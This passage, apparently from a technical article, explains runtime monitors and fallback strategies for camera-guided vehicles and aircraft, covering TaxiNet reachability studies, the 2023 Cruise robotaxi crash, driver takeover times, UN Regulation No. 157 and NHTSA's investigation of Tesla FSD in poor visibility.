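He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, use a similar pair of limits in a monitor for an aircraft that follows the runway centreline by camera. The monitor raises an alarm if the heading error exceeds 10 degrees and does not fall to 8 degrees or less within about ten seconds. The wait filters out brief errors that the steering corrects by itself, but it is long enough for an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second and pointing 10 degrees off course to drift almost 9 metres sideways.

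### When the simple controller can't see

The braking rule assumes that the switch has an accurate value for the gap. That is reasonable when a trusted sensor measures the gap, but a car that relies on its camera gets it from the same network that the monitor has just flagged. If the network has missed a pedestrian, the computed gap is far too large and the switch leaves the advanced controller in charge.

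The simple controller has the same problem, since no short, verifiable program reliably finds pedestrians in camera images. Designers can avoid this problem by giving the fallback a task that needs less vision. He and colleagues list options ranging from dead reckoning, which estimates the aircraft's position from its last known position, speed and heading, to stopping and contacting a remote operator. Dead reckoning gets less accurate the further the aircraft travels. Stopping needs very little information, but it is only safe if the aircraft or car is in a reasonable place to stop.

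### TaxiNet: finding the images that lead off the runway

Two linked studies built a complete fallback for a camera-guided aircraft and measured how many failures it prevented. The aircraft was a simulated Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 metres per second, with a camera on its right wing. A network called TaxiNet estimated p, the distance from the centreline, and θ, the heading error, and a fixed rule turned the estimates into steering:

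turn rate = tan(−0.74p − 0.44θ)

The aircraft failed if it left the runway, which at one of the airports meant straying 10 metres or more from the centreline.

Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, trained a monitor to recognise images that would lead to this failure. To label the training images they used reachability analysis, which works backwards from the failure to find every starting state that ends in it. For a starting state x, let

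V(x) = the smallest distance to the runway edge over the next 8 seconds

with distances beyond the edge counted as negative. If V(x) is zero or less, the aircraft will leave the runway. All such states together make up the failure set.

The calculation depends on how TaxiNet would steer in each state, which no formula gives. The researchers used a flight simulator to generate the camera image at about a million combinations of position and heading, ran TaxiNet on each image and recorded the turn rate. A numerical solver then computed V from those records. This is much quicker than simulating a separate trip from every state. A follow-up paper, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024), estimated that simulating a million trips would take about 70 days, while its own version of the analysis took about 15 hours.

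Images from states inside the failure set were automatically labelled "unsafe". The 2023 training set had 240,000 images: 20,000 for each combination of three runways, two times of day and two kinds of cloud cover. The monitor was an ordinary image classifier trained on these labels. In tests at a new time of day, and at two airports it had not been trained on, it flagged 90% to 97% of the unsafe images.

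The classifier picked up some patterns specific to TaxiNet. It flagged images with certain runway markings, which TaxiNet tended to mistake for the centreline. It also flagged one daytime view but accepted nearly the same view at night, when the runway lights helped TaxiNet find its position. But the classifier did badly on a runway with yellow lines, which confused TaxiNet and did not appear in the training images.

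### How much the slowing helped

The fallback reduced the aircraft's speed by 0.01 metres per second for each flagged image and restored normal control at the first image the monitor accepted. Slowing helps because the aircraft turns more tightly at the same turn rate and has more time to reach a spot where TaxiNet works again. If the flags continue, the aircraft eventually stops.

On one test runway, 25.75% of starting states led to failure without the fallback and 18.24% with it. With the newer monitor from the 2024 study, the figure fell to 14.83%, which is 42% lower than without the fallback. Some of the remaining failures were probably unavoidable, since an aircraft that starts near the runway's edge and points outwards can't turn in time.

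The fallback may also have been too gentle. The full system processed 25 images a second, so even if every image were flagged and triggered a cut in speed, the aircraft would take 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop. With cuts this small, a single false alarm hardly matters. Braking harder would presumably save more aircraft but make false alarms more disruptive.

False alarms became common when Chakraborty and colleagues adjusted the monitor's threshold, which was now intended to flag at least 99.5% of unsafe images. They chose the threshold using a statistical guarantee that holds if new images resemble the ones used to set it. The average share of unsafe images flagged rose from 98.0% to 99.2%, slightly short of the target because the test conditions were new. Overall accuracy fell from 94.3% to 89.8%. At San Francisco airport, one of two airports new to the monitor, accuracy fell to about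 71%, and nearly all the mistakes were false alarms.

The return rule is weak because a single wrongly accepted image gives control back to TaxiNet. The monitor's mistakes were concentrated near the boundary of the failure set, where two images can look almost identical although only one leads off the runway. An aircraft close to that boundary could therefore lose its fallback when it needs it. Requiring several accepted images in a row would be an easy improvement.

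The 2024 study also tested steering by a noisy GPS-like position whenever the monitor raised a flag. This too shrank the failure set considerably, and it let the aircraft keep moving. It works only because a taxiing aircraft mainly needs to know where it is on the runway, and it can't help a car that has to detect pedestrians.

### Why prediction error was a poor guide

Both studies also tried a more obvious way to train the monitor, labelling an image unsafe whenever TaxiNet's estimate was far from the truth, but the labels matched the real failures poorly. Starting from some states, the estimate was well off but the aircraft corrected itself within a few images and stayed on the runway, while from others the error was small and the aircraft still ended up on the grass. Raising or lowering the error threshold changed which states were wrongly labelled without solving the problem.

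The steering rule shows one way this can happen. Suppose TaxiNet overestimates p by 0.6 and underestimates θ by 1. The first error changes the sum inside the rule by −0.444 and the second changes it by +0.44, so the aircraft steers almost as it would with perfect vision. If both errors had the same sign, their effects would add up, even though the total size of the error would be the same. The aircraft's position also matters, since a slight right turn is harmless on the centreline but dangerous a metre from the right-hand edge.

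The researchers trained five versions of TaxiNet and flagged images on which they disagreed, but this worked no better. In part of the failure set, all five agreed on a wrong answer, and near the middle of the range they often disagreed about images that led to no failure.

Reachability labels directly identify the errors that affect safety, but they require a realistic simulator and a system simple enough to analyse. The aircraft has three state variables and an empty runway, while a car in traffic has many more variables, including other drivers' intentions. Nobody has computed a comparable failure set for a car in traffic.

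### Fallbacks in several steps

Stopping after every flag would cost a lot of availability, so some designs try milder reactions first. *Connected Dependability Cage* proposes a sequence for a car that runs several different perception models at once:

1. If one model disagrees with the majority about an object close to the car's path, the car ignores that model and combines the others.
2. If the scene contains something unlike the training data, the car stops using all its learned models. It switches to a program that groups lidar points into clusters and applies fixed size rules, so that a rectangle of a certain size counts as a vehicle and a cylinder as a pedestrian.
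3. If neither step is enough, the car performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre such as an emergency stop. A remote control centre can also step in.

The lidar program is an attempt to build a simple controller that can sense its surroundings. It can't recognise traffic lights, but it can keep the car from hitting most solid objects.

Tests in a car park covered only the last step. In one, the researchers stuck a picture of a car on a box and placed it in the road. The camera model detected a truck, the lidar model detected no vehicle, and the test car made an emergency stop. With only two models there was no majority, so the car had no basis for deciding which one to ignore. In the other test, a person lay on the road, the monitor flagged the unusual posture, and the car stopped. The researchers had not yet tested the switch to the lidar program. A person lying down would be a hard case for that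 program because they don't look much like an upright cylinder.

Tsai and Hariri measured how often a fallback was good enough when a car's route commands were faulty, rather than its vision. In their simulation, the car received commands that were safe at that moment but would make it skip a required checkpoint, enter a forbidden area or use up its travel budget. Their monitor simulates each command several steps ahead and rejects it if any predicted state is unsafe or makes the trip impossible to finish. The fallback then keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

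Over 108 simulated trips, this raised the share of completed trips from 44% to 73%. With a Simplex switch that checked only for immediate driving danger, the share stayed at 44% because the commands posed no immediate danger. Predicting further ahead also helped. With a one-step prediction, the car completed 52% of its trips and used the fallback about 17 times per trip. With four steps, it completed 72% and used the fallback about five times per trip, but the monitor then rejected 8% of the sound commands in trips without faults.

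In all 30 remaining failures, the fallback had been activated but was not enough. Detection was late or absent in only nine of them. Twenty-four involved a breach of the basic driving-safety limits, and 21 happened in dense traffic, so staying in lane and slowing down was not safe everywhere. Most of these trips needed a better fallback, and a better monitor would have done little for them.

### Letting a language model choose the fallback

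A fixed list of fallbacks can't fit every situation. A delivery drone whose landing spot is occupied might land in a field or a car park, or hover and wait, and the right choice depends on what is in the way. Language models can reason about scenes that engineers didn't list in advance, but they take seconds to produce an answer.

In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) handled the delay of querying a large language model by splitting the work between two models. A small, fast model compares a description of the scene with descriptions from the drone's earlier flights and flags anything too different. A flag triggers a query to the large model, which either lets the drone continue or selects one of the prepared fallbacks. Until the answer arrives, the flight controller keeps the drone on a path from which it can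 still reach every fallback. In practice the drone usually slows down, which gives the large model more time to respond.

In all 500 simulated flights, the drone reached the fallback that the language model had chosen. An earlier method that ignored the delay succeeded 23% of the time, and a planner that began looking for a route only after the danger was confirmed succeeded 15% of the time. These figures measure whether the drone could still carry out the choice, not whether the choice was right. On a separate set of written scenarios for an air taxi, GPT-4 correctly decided between continuing and using a fallback 90% of the time. It missed 11% of the dangerous situations and called for a fallback in 10% of the harmless ones.

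The simulation assumed that an answer would arrive within 1.5 seconds. On real hardware, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. In 18.9 seconds, the drone travels 47 metres at its average speed of 2.5 metres per second, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 260 metres. The more accurate model was therefore too slow for this design. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably choose better, but a remote model still depends on a network connection that can fail.

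*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone that does the slow work before the alarm. While the drone flies normally, a vision-language model looks for possible landing places, which takes about 6 seconds, and another model lists things that could go wrong nearby, such as high temperatures or injured workers, which takes 4 to 16 seconds. When the monitor raises an alarm, the drone only has to check the stored places against that list and plan a path. The check takes 0.011 seconds and the planning takes 1.28 seconds.

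An object detector describes what is near a possible path, for example "person on a ladder", and the check tests whether that description is closer in meaning to a listed danger than ordinary safe scenes are. On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, the best version reached a balanced accuracy of 90% (the average of its accuracy on dangerous and on safe scenes). Asking a reasoning model directly reached 87% at best. But the check's accuracy depended heavily on which text-comparison model it used, and with two other models it scored only 73% and 66%.

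This approach is fast enough for many vehicles, but it relies on vision twice. A roof that was empty when the drone stored its location may have people on it a minute later, and the drone will detect them only if its object detector works. If a failing camera triggered the alarm, that detection is unreliable too.

A language model can also fail to give a usable answer in time. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a system for autonomous ships in which the model receives a camera image with numbered manoeuvres drawn on it and returns a number. If the answer is late or badly formed, the ship holds its position and notifies a remote operations centre. A person with a joystick can override everything. Holding position is a sensible default for a ship in open water, but it is much less suitable for a drone with a nearly empty battery and hardly suitable at all for a car in a motorway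 lane.

### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

The best-documented case of a harmful fallback on a public road involved an empty driverless taxi in San Francisco, operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

At about 9:30 p.m., the robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both cars set off towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A pedestrian stepped into it against the signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The table gives times relative to the moment the robotaxi hit her.

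| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk. The robotaxi is travelling at 5.5 mph and speeding up |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane. It has reached 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead. Braking now would have avoided her |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi sends its first braking and steering commands, at 19.1 mph |
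| 0 | Its front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph. The software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | A spinning wheel puts the car into a degraded mode, which slows it to a stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Without the wheel slip it might have gone on for 100 feet. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over.

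According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software's Collision Detection Subsystem made the car either pull out of traffic or stay still after a collision, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case, the subsystem wrongly classified a frontal impact as a lateral one and made the car pull over.

The classification was wrong partly because the car had lost track of the pedestrian shortly before the impact and its own body hid her from the lidar. A mapping error also contributed to the movement. But a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout the time she was under the car, and the software briefly detected legs without classifying or tracking them.

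In this case the software misclassified a collision, and no monitor had flagged a vision prediction as unreliable. The case is still relevant because the software followed the same steps as a reaction policy. It detected that something had gone wrong, assigned the problem a type and looked up the reaction for that type. The detection was correct but the type was wrong, so the software chose the one reaction that made the injury worse. A car that always stayed still after a collision, without classifying it, would have done less harm.

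The software also treated its label as certain, a mistake that the expected-harm rule avoids. If driving on with a person under the car is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, staying still is better whenever the chance that someone is trapped exceeds about 1 in 1,000. The 1,000-fold ratio is invented, and many people would choose a higher one. The robotaxi had just braked hard for an object it treated as a possible person, so whatever label the software had assigned, the chance was far higher than 1 in 1,000.

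Koopman recommends that a car not move after a collision until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it. He argues that a short wait for remote staff is justified even if it holds up traffic. The robotaxi waited a twentieth of a second, and he suggests that public criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking streets may have pushed the design towards moving quickly.

Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, two days after California suspended its permits, and on 2 November recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars. It estimated that the fault could cause further collisions with a risk of serious injury, at a rate of one every 10 to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars drove 30,000 miles a year, that would be between about three collisions a year and one every three and a half years. Ordinary road testing would be unlikely to find a fault that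 rare.

Cruise responded with a software update to the same subsystem. It stated that a car with the update would have stayed still on 2 October, and it planned to install the update on its driverless fleet before resuming service. The update corrects the response to this kind of collision, but a car could still react wrongly to a collision that fits none of the software's types, unless it stays still by default when it is unsure.

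### Stopping in lane or pulling over

Koopman points out that SAE J3016, which defines the term "minimal risk condition", only requires a stable stop that is meant to reduce the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the car may not be in the safest available state. The remaining risk can be large, and it depends on where and how the car stops.

| Fallback | What the car needs to know | Main hazards |
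|---|---|---|
| Slowing and continuing | The lane, and roughly what is ahead | Hitting something the camera missed; slow travel in fast traffic |
| Stopping in lane | The lane, for a few seconds | A collision from behind; blocked traffic and emergency vehicles |
| Pulling over | The next lane, the kerb or shoulder, and everyone nearby | Hitting a cyclist, a pedestrian or a car alongside |
| Staying still after a collision | Almost nothing | Blocked traffic; a second collision |

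Pulling over gives the car the best final position but relies most on its perception, which may be unreliable after a flag. If the monitor's output suggests that the camera is missing objects, the car shouldn't rely on that camera to cross a cycle lane. Stopping in lane needs much less information but endangers the traffic behind. That risk is usually acceptable on a quiet street at 30 km/h, but it may be far too high in the fast lane of a motorway at night. A stopped car can also cause problems on city streets for a long time, as stalled Waymo robotaxis have done.

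The type of error can help determine whether the car should pull over or stop in lane. A fault in the forward camera leaves the side and rear sensors usable, so pulling over may still be reasonable. A fault in the software that combines all the sensors affects every direction, so stopping in lane is probably safer. A car can also stop in lane first and pull over once a second sensor or a remote operator has confirmed that the way is clear.

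The rules leave much of this open. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, requires the car to slow down within its lane, aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s² and switch on its hazard lights. Stopping from 130 km/h at that rate takes nine seconds and 163 metres, which gives drivers behind some time to react. A later amendment lets the car change lanes during the manoeuvre if that reduces the risk. The regulation was written for cars with a person in the driving seat, so the manoeuvre normally begins only after that person has not responded to a request to take over.

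## Handing control back to the driver

Handing control back to the driver is an attractive response to an unreliable camera, because the driver may see what the camera has missed. But the handover takes time, and the car keeps moving meanwhile. Once a condition such as fog or glare appears, the system has to recognise it, decide what to do and alert the driver. The driver then has to look up, understand the situation and act.

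Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) in fog that limits visibility to 60 metres, and a broken-down lorry comes into view. Without braking, the car will reach the lorry in 60 / 25 = 2.4 seconds. The times in the table are invented and fairly optimistic.

| Interval | Time taken | Distance left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| System recognises that it can't see far enough | 0.3 s | 52.5 m |
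| System decides to hand over | 0.1 s | 50 m |
| Alert starts | 0.1 s | 47.5 m |
| Driver looks at the road | 0.5 s | 35 m |
| Driver understands the situation | 0.7 s | 17.5 m |
| Driver's foot reaches the brake | 0.4 s | 7.5 m |

The whole chain fits into 2.4 seconds, but the car still hits the lorry at about 83 km/h. Stopping from 90 km/h at 6 m/s² takes 52 metres, so braking would have to start within about 0.3 seconds of the lorry appearing. The car could only just manage that if it braked as soon as it recognised the problem, and no driver could respond to an alert that quickly.

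At 61 km/h, the same driver with the same delays could only just stop in time. If the car kept its original speed but the lorry were moving at 15 metres per second, the gap would close at 10 metres per second and the driver would have six seconds.

The cause of the problem affects whether a handover is worthwhile. If dirt covers the camera lens, the driver can probably still see the road well through the windscreen. Low sun may dazzle both the camera and the driver, but the driver can lower a visor. In fog, the driver may see no farther than the camera, so the car should slow down no matter who is driving.

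### How long drivers take to respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. It measured takeover time from the alert, or from the hazard if there was no alert, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The average was 2.72 seconds, in which the car in the example would travel 68 metres. Averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

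The longest of these came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and they used much of it. People generally took longer when they had more time, so a driver who responded slowly may have been able to respond faster. Urgent cases are therefore a better comparison for the foggy road. Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the studies and estimated how much each circumstance changed the average time. Their baseline was an urgent request with a sound, made to someone who was looking at another task with both hands free, in a car that did not need supervision.

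| Change from the baseline | Estimated average takeover time |
|---|---|
| None | 2.15 s |
| Car that the driver has to supervise | 1.62 s |
| Vibration added to the sound | 1.80 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s |
| Other road users to take into account | 2.58 s |
| No sound | 2.66 s |
| Phone or other device in the hand | 2.71 s |
| No urgency | 3.43 s |

The effects multiply in this model, so the estimate rises from 2.15 to about 4.0 seconds for a driver who is holding a phone in traffic and gets a silent alert.

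Drivers seem to take longer to resume control when their hands are occupied than when only their mind is. In experiments that compared the two conditions directly, a handheld device added 1.33 seconds on average, while a visual task on a fixed screen added 0.29. Listening tasks and mentally demanding tasks had no clear effect in the model. Zhang and colleagues point to evidence that moving the arms back to the controls takes longer than noticing and processing the alert. They recommend that drivers not use handheld devices when they might have to take over urgently, and suggest a mounted display as a safer option.

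Drivers took over faster on real roads than in simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose individual averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. However, these were probably test drivers, who were watching for trouble. Practice also matters, since participants in the earlier experiments responded about a second faster on their second takeover. An ordinary owner may drive for months before having to take over for the first time, possibly in fog. The simulator figures may be closer to that owner's response, although only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

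An average also reveals little about the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Takeover times have a long tail, with a few people taking far longer than the rest. If the times followed a log-normal distribution, a common shape for reaction times, with an average of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation half as large, one driver in 20 would need more than 5.2 seconds and one in 100 more than 7.2. Real tails may be worse because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the published averages left out people who never responded.

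### Touching the controls and regaining control

A driver can take hold of the wheel before knowing what to do. Liang and colleagues therefore distinguish the moment when the driver is physically ready from the first conscious input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake more than 10% of the way. Drivers take about the same time to get their hands and feet into position in different situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex, but the time to the first conscious input varies much more.

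Even that input is only the start of manual driving, and it may be poorly judged. In some of the experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered too hard. A short takeover time can therefore be a sign of danger, and a manufacturer that optimised its alerts for speed alone might cause more drivers to swerve into the next lane.

Liang and colleagues propose judging a handover by its takeover buffer:

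takeover buffer = time available − takeover time

In the fog example, the alert comes with 1.9 seconds left and the driver takes 1.6 seconds to respond, leaving a buffer of 0.3 seconds, which is far too short to stop the car. If the driver took 2.72 seconds, the buffer would be −0.8 seconds and the car would hit the lorry before the driver touched the brake. Liang and colleagues recommend a small positive buffer, because drivers may see no reason for a very early request, treat it as a false alarm and not respond. But the buffer must still be long enough for the manoeuvre itself, which can take several seconds at motorway speed.

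Zhang and colleagues summarise two earlier reviews that give a rough idea of how much time a driver needs to take back control. One concluded that less than 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver, and the other that 10 seconds seemed adequate. At 90 km/h, a car travels 175 metres in 7 seconds and 250 metres in 10. A camera that can see only 60 metres ahead can't give that much warning of an obstacle, however quickly its monitor works. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe figure because crashes depend on extreme cases that their averages don't capture.

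### The ten-second rule in UN Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157 uses the same figure of 10 seconds. The driver of a car approved under it may do something else while the car drives itself. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation, which has been in force since January 2021. In the amended text from UNECE, the UN commission that administers it, a request to take over is called a transition demand and follows a fixed sequence:

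| Time after the demand starts | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car shows a picture of hands and a steering wheel and adds a sound, a vibration or both. Activities on its built-in screens stop |
| 4 s at the latest | The alert becomes stronger and includes vibration, unless the car is stationary |
| 10 s at the earliest | If the driver hasn't taken over, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre |

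The car keeps driving during the handover and may slow down. After a severe failure, it can start the manoeuvre without waiting for the driver. After stopping, it must not move off again without manual input.

The car also has to check beforehand that the driver is able to respond. It must have detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if that has no effect within 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. When the driver takes the wheel after a demand, the car must also confirm that the driver is attentive, for example by looking at the road or the mirrors. Hands on the wheel are not enough, which is close to the distinction that Liang and colleagues make.

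For a planned event, such as the end of the permitted stretch of road, the car must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before the event if nobody responds. At 90 km/h, the car travels 250 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 78 metres to stop at 4 m/s², so it has to issue the demand about 330 metres before the event. For an unplanned event, it only has to issue the demand once it detects the event, which may leave much less than 10 seconds.

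The regulation deals with this by making the car responsible for avoiding the collision. The system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it operates, and must brake or steer if a collision is imminent. The car's permitted speed therefore depends on its detection range. A range of 60 metres allows 80 km/h, and 75 metres allows 90 km/h. The regulation assumes braking at 5 m/s², so stopping from 90 km/h takes 62.5 metres, which leaves 12.5 metres, or half a second, before braking must start. A computer can react in that time, but a driver cannot take over. The car in the fog example would have been going too fast under this rule.

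The system must also detect weather that shortens its range and compensate for it. UNECE gives slowing down and returning control to the driver as examples, but the manufacturer proposes the strategy and an approval authority assesses it. The rules therefore allow the system to hand over control in fog, but they don't rely on the driver to make the emergency stop.

Later amendments kept this basic arrangement. The current version allows lane changes and speeds up to 130 km/h. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted a further supplement in 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The site's summary covers restarting the engine and limits on lane changes, but not the handover deadline.

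### Drivers who must supervise throughout

Most assisted driving on the road today is Level 2, which means the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time and step in whenever necessary. These systems are covered by a separate rule from 2024, UN Regulation No. 171, in which UNECE states that they do not take over the driving task completely, so responsibility stays with the driver. Under Regulation No. 157, by contrast, the car "performs the driving task instead of the driver", according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a British government page.

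In principle, a Level 2 system has no handover problem because the driver is always in charge. An attentive driver would see the fog at about the same time as the camera and could brake without waiting for an alert. The estimate of 1.62 seconds for supervised systems, compared with 2.15 seconds, suggests that supervision helps.

Drivers can't supervise a system whose errors they can't see. A driver may see the car ahead clearly while glare hides it from the camera. Unless the system shows that it has lost that car, the driver has no reason to doubt that it will brake. By the time the driver notices that it isn't braking, there may be too little distance left to avoid a collision.

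People also stop supervising when a system rarely needs them. In October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of a California freeway and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with the driver-assistance system engaged, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Investigators had not confirmed that the system was active. If the driver's account is right, a better alert about camera visibility would have helped little unless it also woke him.

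### The Tesla visibility investigation

The system the driver named, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Level 2. It has been the subject of the most detailed public inquiry into whether a car warns its driver when its cameras can't see. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) records that in one of them a Tesla killed a pedestrian. The car was a 2021 Model Y, according to the CarComplaints.com article *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

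In mid-2021, Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. At the same time, it introduced a degradation detection system, which is a safety monitor in the sense used here. The system is meant to detect when the camera images aren't clear enough and warn the driver.

By March 2026 the investigation covered nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system had failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, had given no alert until immediately before the crash, or both, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Missed objects like these leave the driver less time than any other kind of error.

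Tesla started work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. By the company's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars, but it would not necessarily have prevented them.

NHTSA believes crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla said limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that the regulator was examining six more crashes for a possible connection. These counts don't give a crash rate, because NHTSA hasn't published how many miles FSD drives in poor visibility or how often its alerts work.

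In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a deeper stage of investigation that can lead to a recall. The case now covers about 3.2 million vehicles. The analysis focuses on whether the system can detect degraded visibility and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond" (NHTSA, 2026).

#### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests on 2 July 2026 in a letter titled *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asks Tesla to divide conditions such as fog and glare into those that the system recognises but drives through, those that make it hand over control, and those that it can't recognise. It excludes conditions the car can deal with by itself, such as ordinary rain by using the wipers or bright light by changing the exposure.

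For each condition that leads to a handover, Tesla has to give four intervals:

- from when the obscured stretch comes into view to when the system recognises the problem;
- from that recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage;
- from first detection to any alert;
- from the alert to the moment the system disengages.

NHTSA also asked what braking or steering the car does before it disengages, and requested any data on how quickly drivers react. With the answers, the regulator could do the same sum as in the fog example, using real figures. If the car doesn't slow down before handing over and the total exceeds the time to a collision, even a driver who pays full attention after the alert couldn't react in time.

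In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA also asked why Tesla made these changes and requested any tests of how they affected drivers' ability to notice the message and respond.

The takeover experiments raise concern about the chime. In the few studies that compared them directly, drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to a sound than to a purely visual alert. A car at 90 km/h travels 35 metres in that time. The statistical model gives a smaller effect of about half a second, or 13 metres. A driver looking out of the side window could also easily miss a yellow message on a screen, and yellow usually signals less urgency than red.

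The change could be reasonable. If the message often appeared in light mist that FSD could handle, drivers would find a chime each time annoying and learn to ignore it. A quiet message might then suit mild conditions, with a loud alert for serious ones. It is not known whether Tesla had that reason, or whether the change played any part in the nine crashes. The case for the change depends partly on how often the message was a false alarm. NHTSA also asked for those counts, along with any changes Tesla had made to reduce needless braking in poor visibility. On the day it sent the letter, the agency closed a separate inquiry into unexpected braking by Teslas, as Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported.

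#### Tesla's position

Tesla states in a footnote on its website that FSD needs active supervision and doesn't make a car autonomous. A driver who accepts those terms should be watching the road in fog, with or without an alert.

The company's other public statements make this position harder to defend. In its letter, NHTSA quotes posts in which Tesla claimed that FSD can drive in "whiteout conditions" and its chief executive, Elon Musk, claimed that it "can operate in all conditions". Musk also told a user that texting while FSD was driving was possible, depending on the surrounding traffic. NHTSA asked Tesla whether each statement was accurate and whether it implied more capability than the system has. The agency wrote that the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest drivers may not have known that FSD could no longer respond to hazards, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

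Tesla also argues that cameras are good enough. On an April 2025 earnings call, it said that a new technique called "direct photon-counting" eliminated the loss of vision caused by glare. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had installed it or in which cars. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, Musk said Tesla gave up radar because vision had become so good that radar only added noise. Jalopnik replies that low visibility has little effect on radar or lidar. This is largely true of radar, but fog can impair lidar as well as cameras. NHTSA has asked Tesla for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

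As a broader defence of FSD, Tesla reports 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with the system engaged, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features, according to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026). Even if that comparison is fair, it combines all driving conditions. Glare accounts for a small share of the miles, so FSD could be safer than manual driving overall and still fail to warn people in glare.

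Tesla's answers to NHTSA were due on 12 August 2026. The engineering analysis was still open in October, and by early December Tesla had not issued a recall or replied publicly, nor had NHTSA closed the analysis. NHTSA has raised a concern about the alerts but has not yet concluded that they are defective.

### Should the alert name the cause?

In an urgent handover, telling the driver the cause of an error may not help, even if the monitor has identified it. Speaking a message such as "Camera blinded by sun" takes about a second and a half, and the car in the fog example covers 37 metres in that time. The driver also doesn't need to know why the camera failed in order to brake.

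The closest evidence in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues comes from directional alerts, which indicate where the hazard is, for example by vibrating one side of the seat. On average, these alerts did not shorten takeover time. Zhang and colleagues caution that the alerts might still help the driver understand the scene and so improve the quality of the response, which takeover time doesn't measure. The location of a hazard is different from the cause of an error, and probably more useful to the driver in the first two seconds. If knowing the location doesn't make drivers faster, telling them about the state of the lens seems unlikely to.

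Information about the cause is more likely to help before the handover. When participants could anticipate a takeover request, for example from the weather or traffic, they responded about half a second faster. Only a handful of studies tested this, and they don't show that a written explanation has the same effect. But a message such as "Fog ahead, be ready to drive" might have a similar effect if it arrived 20 seconds early. It would also give the driver time to put down a phone, which could save more time than any improvement to the alert itself.

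Knowing the cause also helps the driver after the car has slowed or stopped. A driver who knows the lens is dirty can clean it, and one who knows the sun is the problem can expect the system to work again after the next bend. Without an explanation, the driver may switch the system back on and have the same fault a minute later.

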